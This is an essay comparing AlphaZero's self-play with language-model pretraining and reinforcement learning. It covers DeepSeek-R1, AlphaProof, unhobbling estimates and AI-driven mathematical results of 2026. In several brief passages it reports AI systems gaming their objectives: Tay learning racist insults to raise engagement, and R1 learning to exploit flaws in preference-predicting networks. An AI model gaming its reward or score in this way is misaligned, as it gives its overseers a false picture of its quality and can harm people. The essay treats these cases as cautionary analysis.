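AlphaZero's learning method, self-play, cannot teach a human language. Two copies that begin with random strings could exchange messages forever without arriving at English, because nothing in the exchange connects the word "snow" with snow. At best they would invent a private code. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out in 2017 that most of what a person knows comes from other people, whereas everything needed for Go is on the board. To learn a language, the network would have had to begin by imitating human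 writing, but AlphaGo Zero had been remarkable because it learned without human examples.

The search would also have needed a simulator. A computer can work out exactly what a conversation looks like after it adds a sentence, but it can't work out how the other person will answer, or whether a machine built from the instructions will work. The roboticist Chelsea Finn told Quanta Magazine that all the famous results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Simulators for robot arms left out details of touch that matter even for screwing on a bottle cap.

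A learned model like MuZero's could have filled part of the gap, but its errors add up over the steps of a plan. If such a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it predicts all 100 steps of a plan correctly only about 37% of the time. Longer search can make the chosen plans worse, because it picks the plans the model rates highest, including some that rate highly only because the model is wrong about them. More compute would let the model run more often, but correcting it would require observations of the world.

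Scoring a general system's answers is also harder than scoring a game of chess, because no rule settles whether an answer to a medical question or an essay on the causes of a war is good. People could judge, but a person who judged one answer a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 370 years to judge as many answers as AlphaZero played training games of chess. An automatic score could replace human judges, but it is easy to get wrong. Domingos gave the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016 whose objective was to engage people. It learned that racist insults were an effective way to engage them, and Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day.

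Someone could instead train a second network to predict human judgments, as developers later did for language models, which could already write well. A system that learned from those predictions would tend to find outputs that the network overrated, much as Wang's adversary found weaknesses in KataGo, and more compute would make it better at finding them.

The search would also have failed. Chess offers about 35 legal moves in a typical position and Go about 250, so AlphaZero's 800 simulations average 23 tries per move in chess and three in Go, and in practice the search spends most of them on a few good candidates. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Jang pointed out that a search over steps of reasoning would almost never try the same one twice, so a formula that depends on counting tries would not work. If 800 simulations try 800 different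 sentences once each, every sentence gets a search probability of 1/800, however good or bad it is, and training on those probabilities would not teach the network which sentences to prefer.

Searching one token at a time would reduce the number of options, but Jang suspected that it might favour obvious next thoughts that are correct but lead nowhere. More compute would allow more simulations, but far too few to cover the possibilities. The search would need a network that could already pick out the few sensible continuations, which again means one trained on human text. Jang did not rule out that some form of search would work for language models. He thought it suited mathematics better than, say, a business negotiation, because a mathematician can often tell which paths look good and back out of the others.

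Besiroglu was therefore right that text and context would not have turned AlphaZero into a general system. Supplying all the missing parts would have meant building a language model and then adding reinforcement learning to it. By the same test, language models are closer to being general, since what they still lack is mostly scoring and practice.

### Where the method did spread

AlphaZero's approach also worked on some problems outside games, when engineers could give them exact rules and a score. DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) looked for quicker ways to multiply grids of numbers, an operation that computers perform constantly. Each move was one step of a possible procedure, and procedures with fewer multiplications scored higher. For 4-by-4 grids in arithmetic that uses only 0 and 1, it found a procedure with 47 multiplications. The previous best, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaDev (2023) used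 a similar approach to write short computer programs. It found faster ways to sort small lists, and engineers added them to a widely used programming library. In both cases, people had first turned the problem into a game in which a computer could work out exactly what each move did.

Quanta Magazine's article described a hypothetical program that would learn to fold proteins by trying to beat its own best score. AlphaFold later succeeded at the problem, but it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already worked out in the laboratory.

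DeepMind's AlphaProof (2024) made progress in mathematics, where rlCoP had stalled, by combining AlphaZero's reinforcement learning with a pretrained language model. A second language model translated many ordinary mathematical problems into a form that a computer could check, which gave AlphaProof far more to practise on than rlCoP's fixed collection of 2018. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including the hardest, but it took up to three days on a single problem, while human contestants have four and a half hours for three.

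## How did general systems come about, and how much did unhobbling add?

AlphaZero became very good at individual games but never became broad. Language models gained breadth first, when pretraining on text made them passable at a huge range of tasks, and reinforcement learning later made them very good at some of those tasks.

### Breadth came from text

A model that learns to predict text gets practice at whatever the text is about. Learning some chemistry helps it predict the next line of a worked chemistry problem, and learning to track what a program does helps it predict the next line of code. Developers don't need a separate score for chemistry or programming, because training only measures how well the model predicts the next word. But pretraining rewards matching what people wrote even when they were wrong, so it does little to make a model outperform the people it learns from.

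Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, give a similar history. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found modern reinforcement learning. They write that agents like AlphaZero never moved from simulations, which have closed problems and one exact reward, to the open-ended problems of the real world. Models that learned from human text could do so much more that researchers largely dropped the older approach.

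Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026 (Patel, 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, mainly because researchers had improved at filtering text and at generating artificial text to add to it.

Chatbots built this way were still poor at problems that take many steps. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model. It was trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long, useful chain of thought before answering. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method four months later.

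### Depth came from checkable tasks

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. They used reinforcement learning alone to turn it into R1-Zero. Like AlphaGo Zero, R1-Zero got no human demonstrations in this training. The process repeats four steps:

1. The model gets a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem or a programming exercise with tests.
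2. It writes 16 separate attempts, each with some reasoning and a final answer.
3. A program scores each attempt by checking the answer or running the code. It also checks the format, but ignores what the reasoning says.
4. Training makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

The strength of each adjustment depends on a number called the advantage, A:

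A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are taken over all 16 scores. Suppose four attempts are right and score 1, and the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. Other parts of the full formula limit how much a single update can change the model.

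AlphaZero's search gave its network a better move to imitate at every turn. R1-Zero had no search, and its only feedback was whether a whole attempt, often thousands of tokens long, had succeeded. Over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each, it made about 5.3 million attempts, an eighth of the number of chess games AlphaZero played in training. With no other feedback, its score on the 2024 AIME, a demanding contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although nobody had trained it to do either.

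The model may have picked up some of these habits from its pretraining text, which contained many worked solutions and some answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on a small mathematics model released before o1, when there was no text from reasoning models to copy. It scored 22.3% on the same contest, compared with 7.9% for a version with ordinary post-training, a gain that imitation of other reasoning models can't explain.

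The next table compares three models built on the same pretrained base. DeepSeek-V3 had ordinary post-training, R1-Zero had only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and R1 was the finished product.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, percentile among humans) | 58.7 | 80.4 | 96.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
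| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (open-ended requests, win rate) | 70.0% | 24.7% | 87.6% |

R1-Zero improved most on tasks that a program could score. It scored below the base model's 58.6% on following instructions, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. The team fixed these problems with thousands of example conversations, more supervised training, and a second round of reinforcement learning that included networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used those networks for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit the networks' mistakes.

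The gain in fixing software was small for a different reason. Those tasks can be checked, but running the tests takes so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on them. AlphaZero and R1 both depended on quick practice as well as clear results.

Reinforcement learning also needed a strong base model. Guo and colleagues first tried general-purpose models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their answers became longer but repetitive, and they did not improve meaningfully on the AIME. Models with 32 billion or more parameters did improve. The formula suggests one reason is that a model that starts too weak will almost never have a success to learn from. A model that solves a problem in 15.6% of attempts will succeed at least once in a group of 16 about 93% of the time, while one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts will do so less than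 0.2% of the time.

DeepSeek's team also tried AlphaZero-style tree search. They had the model divide its reasoning into steps, used a second network to judge which steps looked promising, and trained both networks on the answers the search found. They limited how many continuations the search could explore at each point to keep it manageable, but the search then got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train the second network to judge unfinished reasoning. Search helped a trained model answer questions, but repeated rounds of search and training did not keep improving the model as they had improved AlphaZero.

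Guo and colleagues stressed that their failure did not prove the approach hopeless, and other researchers have returned to it. *DeepSearch* (2025) uses tree search during training, but each branch is a 256-token passage and a path has at most about 64 passages. Shorter and longer passages worked less well.

### AlphaProof and the claim about AlphaZero

AlphaZero's search did work in formal mathematics. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean does the job that the rules do in chess. It rejects invalid steps, works out what remains to be proved after each valid one, and detects when the proof is finished. A pretrained language model narrows the endless possible next steps to a few sensible ones,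 which makes the search manageable.

According to Silver and Sutton, AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years, then generated a hundred million more by practising with Lean. DAIR.AI's summary of the AlphaProof paper says the practice problems came from a version of Google's Gemini model, which translated about a million problems in ordinary language into 80 million formal statements. Many of the translations must have been wrong, but AlphaProof could still practise on them, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement that it can try to prove or disprove.

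AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system for geometry, together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a result that Google DeepMind (2024) equated with a silver medal. People first translated the problems into Lean by hand. According to Nature Asia (2025), AlphaProof's developers still saw limits on other kinds of difficult problem. AI systems have since gone much further in mathematics.

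Besiroglu's claim that giving AlphaZero text and context "wouldn't really have worked" holds up, even though AlphaProof is close to AlphaZero plus a language model. The language model supplied AlphaProof's knowledge, and the result was an excellent specialist that could not read the contest paper without help. DeepSeek got a much broader system by keeping AlphaZero's general idea of learning from results and dropping its search.

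His analogy with today's models is weaker, because a fairly simple training method, applied to the kind of broad pretrained model that AlphaZero lacked, greatly improved reasoning within about two years of ChatGPT. This supports Patel's suggestion that the pretrained model was the main missing piece. It gives less support to the claim that everything else will be as easy to add, because the method worked best where DeepSeek could score answers easily and reliably.

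### Aschenbrenner's account of unhobbling

Aschenbrenner's opening chapter divides AI progress into three parts: more compute, more efficient algorithms, and unhobbling. He estimated that compute and algorithmic efficiency each contributed a factor of about three a year. Unhobbling was harder to express as a rate, so he argued from examples. After training on human feedback, a small model gave answers that people preferred to those of a model over 100 times larger. On some mathematics problems, letting models reason step by step helped as much as increasing compute more than tenfold. GPT-4's success rate on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, rose from 5% for the base model to 20% at release, and to nearly 40% with better post-training and tools.

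Aschenbrenner expected more such gains to turn chatbots into something like remote colleagues by 2027. One would come from letting models think for longer. Assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, he estimated that the models of 2024 could make good use of only the equivalent of a few minutes' thought. He guessed that a fairly small amount of reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors, so that they could use hours' or even months' worth.

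That guess held up well for the first step. Guo and colleagues report that R1 used an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests, and over 18,000 on the hardest problems. At Aschenbrenner's rate, that is about an hour and a half of thought on average and three hours on the hardest. Months of useful thought are a much larger step, and reasoning for three hours about a self-contained puzzle doesn't show that a model can manage a project.

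"Unhobbling" describes R1 only in part. Its base model could already solve some of the problems, but it became reliable only after training that changed the model itself. The small models that failed to improve show that removing a limit does little when a model has little underlying ability.

### Measuring the gains

Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The unit, compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which developers would need to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. Most of the techniques they surveyed, such as tools and better prompts, were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Adding them usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

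These figures can't simply be combined, because each technique was tested on tasks that suited it. Ten fivefold gains would multiply to almost ten million, and nobody thinks ten prompting tricks and tools help that much on work in general.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) applied the same idea to reasoning models. Epoch fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for OpenAI's earlier models. It used the curve to estimate how much compute would be needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the estimated compute of GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor. On difficult science questions, o1's gain was equivalent to using nine times as much pretraining compute. Estimates for other tests and for Anthropic's Claude models ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably added less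 than 20% to the compute.

A tenfold gain equals about two years of growth in compute at Aschenbrenner's rate, so the first reasoning models gained a lot for the money spent on them. But only about half of the gain came from training. The rest came from letting the model think for longer, which in Claude's case meant writing 10 to 20 times as much text. Developers pay for the training once, but the longer thinking adds to the cost of every problem the model works on.

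Epoch acknowledges that the estimate is rough. It relies on few models, on guesses about which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and on a curve that ignores other improvements in pretraining. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more than these weaknesses. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch looked at showed essentially no benefit from reasoning, and the gains were slight in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. Most benchmarks consist of short tasks with clear answers, which suit reasoning models, so the average gain in real work could be considerably smaller.

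A later estimate covers more than unhobbling, since it combines gains from better data, designs and post-training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach a given level of ability. That amount fell about 60-fold a year, or by half every two months. The figure depends on how much weight its author chose to give each level.

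It also measures how easily developers can reach a level of ability that others have already reached. This may be much easier than getting there first, because a company at the frontier has no stronger model to imitate. In DeepSeek's experiments, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 47.0% on the AIME after its own reinforcement learning, but 72.6% after imitating examples generated with R1.

None of these measurements applies to an ability that more pretraining would not produce at all. If no amount of text teaches a model to learn a job over several months, that ability has no equivalent in compute. Missing abilities of this kind matter most to the argument.

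### What "full context" has and has not supplied

The other half of the hypothetical fix for AlphaZero was context, meaning the information a worker has about the job. Providing language models with context has turned out to involve several separate problems.

The ability to handle long inputs has advanced furthest. According to Aschenbrenner, the text a leading model could take in at once grew from about 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 to more than a million in 2024, which is longer than *War and Peace*. Reasoning training also helped models use long inputs. On a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, R1 scored 82.5%, compared with 73.3% for DeepSeek-V3. But much of what an experienced employee knows isn't written down, so a longer input can't include it.

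A model may also fail to act on information it has. Erdil told Patel about Claude's attempts in early 2025 to play *Pokémon Red*, a game it had not been specifically trained on. Claude could probably have given decent advice to a player stuck in the Mount Moon cave, because the internet is full of guides to the game. But when Claude played, it got stuck there for 48 hours.

Memory between sessions is less developed. Silver and Sutton observed in 2025 that little or nothing usually carries over from one conversation to the next. Developers can work around this by saving notes and adding them to the model's next input. Notes work well for facts, such as a client's preferences or the reason for an earlier decision, but they are a poor substitute for skills learned through practice, because the model has to start from the written description each time.

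Tools and computer use have improved quickly. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator when it came out in January 2025, and that spring Silver and Sutton still described agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen and controls as prototypes. The best systems of 2026 can complete long AI research tasks that require them to write code, run it and respond to the results. In programming, an error message arrives within seconds. Tool use has further to go in jobs where feedback is slower. In November 2026 Patel remarked that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but could not be his video editor, and he called it a narrow intelligence for that reason. This is one employer's experience, but video editing happens entirely on a computer, so the lack of a body can't explain the failure.

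The largest gap is in learning on the job. A model's connection strengths normally stay fixed after training, so a year of work leaves it no more skilled than on the first day. It could in principle be trained further on each day's work, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Besiroglu proposed a test of this ability in 2025. He said he would change his mind substantially if an AI could download a game too new for any guide to exist and play it to the end. Nineteen months later, Patel still listed how quickly people master unfamiliar video games as one of the main differences between humans and AI.

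Patel's position had shifted by then. In April 2025 he had asked why long tasks on a computer should be harder to unlock than reasoning. By November 2026 he had spent a year and a half arguing that models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits how useful they are at work. But he expected superintelligence by 2030, because he thought narrow systems that are good at AI research could find the missing learning methods themselves. If he is right, unhobbling matters less to the argument.

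### Silver and Sutton's alternative

Silver and Sutton think the field has been relying on the wrong source of knowledge, human text. In their view, models have used up most of the text that could improve them in mathematics, programming and science, and text can't contain discoveries that nobody has made. They expect learning from experience to overtake learning from text. Future agents would learn continuously over months or years, act in the world as well as in conversation, and receive rewards based on the results of their actions.

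Silver and Sutton use a cake to illustrate the change from rewards based on human judgment to rewards based on consequences. An expert who judges a recipe by reading it can only reward what they already believe makes a cake good, so a system trained on such judgments can't discover a recipe that experts underrate. Someone who has eaten the cake can report whether it was good. Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn from many such consequences, including exam results, sales and heart rates, with a neural network choosing which signals matter for a user's goal. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The choice of signals would then be corrected based on how satisfied the user was with the results.

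This would provide scores for many tasks that have none today, but they would arrive slowly. Suppose a fitness assistant needs two months to see whether its advice worked. With a million users, it would collect six million results a year and take more than seven years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played in nine hours. The scores can also be misleading. For example, a drug that slows the heart would improve a score based on heart rate without making anyone fitter. User feedback could catch an obvious error like this, but subtler ones might go unnoticed for a long time.

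Silver and Sutton offer AlphaProof and DeepSeek's reasoning models as early signs of the change. Both learned a great deal from their own attempts, but they began with pretraining on human text and practised on problems that a computer could check. They therefore support adding experience to language models more than replacing human text with it. The limit on text may also be less firm than Silver and Sutton suggest, since Patel and Han found that better filtering and artificial text had contributed a great deal up to 2026.

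Both men have since started companies. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence and calls artificial training data a big mistake, because the world is far more complex than any simulator. His company, Oak Lab, aims to build a system that never stops learning, and he believes catastrophic forgetting is entirely curable. The company wants to build a trillion-parameter network that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

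Silver left Google DeepMind and became a director of Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, in January 2026. The company plans to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest first funding round in European history, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. In June it agreed to rent Google's newest Nvidia chips to build what Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls "superlearners". Three of the six senior people it had hired by September had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the StarCraft program. The company has yet to show publicly that its approach can produce a general system.

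## Does skill at checkable tasks spread to AI research and other work?

In mathematics, as in AlphaZero's board games, a computer can check the result, and language models now outdo the best people at part of the work. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who called the events of September 2026 "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". If today's systems are as confined to proofs as Deep Blue was to chess, their success is little evidence about an intelligence explosion, but the argument for one requires only that their skill extend to AI research.

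### From four-digit sums to the Riemann hypothesis

Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and solved hardly any problems in a high-school contest in 2024. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Language models next began to solve open mathematical problems, after some false alarms. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left thousands of questions, about 1,200 of which are listed on a website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price announced on Christmas morning 2025 that a language model had solved one. A few hours later, someone pointed out that Erdős had solved it in 1977. Ten days after that, Barreto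 and Price had a solution to a different problem, and nobody could find an earlier one.

| Date in 2026 | Result | How |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Erdős problem 728, on when certain numbers divide others | GPT-5.2 Pro, prompted by Barreto and Price |
| 20 May | Disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946 | Unreleased OpenAI model |
| 1 August | Ten advances, from sphere packing to quantum complexity | Early version of OpenAI's Astra |
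| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem | About 10,000 OpenAI agents |
| October | 706 results released at once | OpenAI |
| 20 November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude |

The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured a limit, and most mathematicians believed him. The model found arrangements with more such pairs than his limit allowed, using algebraic number theory, a distant branch that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Tim Gowers of Cambridge wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". The ten August results were varied, and OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find them at roughly $2,000.

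The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since 1934 mathematicians had wondered whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports a proof that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. The AI agents took 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens, which Patel compared to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster, using AI heavily, obtained a breakdown without any outside force.

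The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is about the points where a certain function equals zero. Those points help determine how often prime numbers occur. In August, Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related question. A proof followed three months later, in 17 million lines of Lean. Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. Experts are still working through a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, which its author had shared with colleagues months earlier.

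Computer checking also makes a low success rate acceptable. In May a team at Google DeepMind reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, less than 3%, at a few hundred dollars per problem. All 353 had already been written in formal logic, so a computer could discard the failures. Otherwise, an expert would have had to study every answer to find the nine correct ones. Bloom complains that people have had an AI write and check papers of 100 to 200 pages that "no human is going to read".

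### What the proofs leave out

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord ranks proof in the middle of mathematical work, above calculation and symbol manipulation but below choosing the right questions and opening new fields. Computers took over the lower tasks long ago.

Choosing good questions matters because there are so many bad ones. There are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. A machine that had to work through them all would never reach the unit distance problem, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond. Human mathematicians somehow arrive at good questions without generating most of the bad ones. Ord thinks there is very little evidence either way on whether AI can do this, because nobody has a good test of the skill. Without one, developers also lack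 a reward to train it with.

He proposes measuring a question's contribution in bits. A yes-or-no question contains all the information in the theorem that settles it, except for one bit, the answer. If a theorem takes 300 bits to write down, whoever asked the question supplied 299 of them. But this measure ignores the proof. The Navier–Stokes question takes only a few lines to state, yet mathematicians had it for decades without being able to answer it.

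New fields are rarer still. Ord's examples include probability theory and the geometry of curved spaces. He thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet it took another two thousand years for anyone to come up with them. He wrote in August 2026, before the two most famous results, and the Riemann proof might count against his view. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, had said in March that such problems are prized partly because solving them should take a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Williams reports that the proof is too long and too rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains either. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) announced the November results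 in order of how "digested" they were, starting with one that already had a human-readable proof.

In September, people also helped direct the agents that found the proof. OpenAI's staff chose which problems the 10,000 agents worked on, and told some groups to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to prove that they break down. When about 100 agents solved a simpler version of the Navier–Stokes problem, without viscosity, the staff judged that the full problem was now the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on.

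Many mathematicians think that even a perfect theorem prover would not fulfil the purpose of mathematics. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that academic mathematics is about understanding, and that people who lack understanding can't work out which answers they need. Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics. They accept that models can solve major problems in many fields but object to companies using those problems as a benchmark.

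### Patel's case that AI research is easier to automate

Patel agrees that mathematicians care more about concepts than about lists of settled conjectures, but he thinks AI companies want a training recipe that produces a smarter model, or the same model for less money, and don't much mind whether anyone understands why it works. Deep learning has advanced for fifteen years without much new theory. AI's skill in mathematics would therefore be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Patel describes that skill as great persistence combined with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. He responds to Ord's point about questions by saying that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask good ones.

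Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, gives the example of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. He believes people could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers had already identified its central mechanism, attention, as a good way to pass information across long sequences and to spread training over many chips. An AI system that had read everything and could keep trying combinations indefinitely might have found the design sooner.

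This is plausible, but it may look easy only in hindsight, like unhobbling in Besiroglu's account. In 2015 attention was one of many promising ideas, and Douglas's account doesn't show how many others a tireless machine would have tried first. AI research has a version of Ord's problem of too many questions, which is that there are too many possible recipes. The problem is milder than in mathematics, because AI researchers have one overriding question, how to get a better model, and a large literature of half-tested answers.

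Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run training on many chips. That would make experiments much easier, but he doubts it would make the resulting models very different in kind. He thinks good ideas would then become more valuable relative to good execution. Patel's argument depends on AI supplying the ideas too, or at least finding them by trying a great many.

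### Who chooses the score?

Trying many ideas only works if something can pick out the good ones. Cindy Wu, replying to Patel's essay on X, argued that someone must first define a score that the AI can't raise by cheating or exploiting the score's flaws. She thinks most of the work of making a general system is turning vague goals into such scores and building the data and practice tasks behind them. She accused Patel of skipping this work by saying that AI will automate the data.

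Patel answered that pretraining already has an excellent score, the loss on text that the model has not seen:

loss = −(1/N) Σ log p

N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability the model gave each token before it appeared. If a model typically gives the right token a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. If a new training recipe raises that probability to 0.30 with the same compute, the loss drops to 1.20, which shows the improvement without requiring human judgment.

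The score is hard to cheat as long as the text is new to the model, but it depends on which text is chosen. If the text comes mostly from encyclopaedias, a recipe that trains on more encyclopaedia-like pages will do well whether or not the model improves at anything else. This matters because much of the progress in pretraining has come from better data filtering, as Patel and Han found. An automated researcher that tested thousands of filters would be good at finding ones that suit the chosen text and little else.

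Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model useful, such as the gains that GPT-4 got from post-training and tools. For broader abilities, Patel suggests other tests:

- How quickly does a model master a video game it has never seen?
- How many open mathematical problems can it solve?
- Could a model that had read only text written before 1700 work out general relativity?

These tests are harder to fake than ordinary benchmarks, but they vary in how well they could guide research. Counting solved problems mostly rewards the skill that models already have. The relativity test needs a new model, pretrained on old text, for every idea a researcher wants to try. It is also so hard that every candidate may fail, in which case the results wouldn't show which method is better. DeepSeek's training had the same problem when all 16 attempts at a question were wrong. Unfamiliar games are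 the most useful of the three, because a model can make partial progress and developers can keep supplying new games. They would measure fast learning, which current models lack, though only within games.

Patel replied that machine learning researchers had developed the better data filters and artificial text without being experts in other fields. An AI that can do machine learning research could continue that work. This reply answers Wu fairly well for pretraining, but it is less convincing for the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, where someone has to know what good work in a field looks like before a program can reward it.

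### Transfer of skills and transfer of methods

Patel's argument is easy to confuse with a stronger one. One claim is that getting better at mathematics makes a model better at other work. Another is that AI research produces methods that developers can use to train models for many kinds of work. AlphaZero shows that the second can be true without the first, since its method carried over from chess to shogi but its trained network did not.

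DeepSeek's R1-Zero provides some of the clearest evidence on whether skills transfer, because its only post-training was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It improved at science questions as well as mathematics, but its skill at contest programming barely carried over to repairing real software, and it became worse at following instructions. Further training restored instruction following in R1 without making it worse at mathematics, so R1-Zero's training had probably disrupted the model's habits more than it had destroyed abilities. Epoch AI's comparison of reasoning models found similarly mixed results, with much smaller gains in creative writing than in mathematics.

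Within mathematics and programming, the systems of 2026 are much broader than earlier ones. In 2024 people had to translate Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, a general model, translated the whole Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verified it in 17 hours. OpenAI's ten August results cover group theory, cryptography and the theory of error-correcting codes, among other fields. But none of these cases includes a comparison with a model that lacked the mathematical training, so they can't show how much that training contributed. They also provide little evidence about work outside abstract fields. Williams thinks AI might be able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast.

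Methods have a better record of spreading to other work. Researchers designed the transformer to beat existing systems at translation, and the same design turned out to be good at predicting text and generating images. Developers used school mathematics and simple programming to work out how to train models to reason, and this training now helps in other fields. Patel's case depends on this kind of transfer. He concedes that today's models are worse than people at almost everything, but his argument only requires them to become good enough at AI research to find better methods. He expects those methods to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

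### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is a reason to doubt that the remaining abilities will come as easily as reasoning did. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. The usual explanation is that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve perception and movement, so people do these things without effort and underestimate how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and it feels hard because people are not very good at it.

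Erdil extended the idea from robots to office work. He told Patel in 2025 that the success of reasoning models should not have been so surprising, since many of AI's milestones since 1950, including chess and Go, had been feats of complex reasoning. Patel had taken that success as a sign that agency might be simple too, but Erdil counted the ability to act sensibly in unfamiliar surroundings among the skills that machines acquire late. When Patel suggested that jobs on a computer are made up of tasks like booking a flight, Erdil answered that everything people do is made up of body movements, and that the hard part is combining the pieces.

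Besiroglu saw AI gaining roughly one major new ability every three years, or for every thousandfold increase in training compute. The first was playing complex games, followed by language and then abstract reasoning. He thought AI still lacked coherence over long periods, agency, and a human-like grasp of images and sound along with text. He also thought the economy could support perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold increase in compute, enough for only about one more ability at the old rate. This estimate depends heavily on what qualifies as one ability, and it assumes that each new ability will need as much compute as the last. That assumption is doubtful because reasoning training needs little compute.

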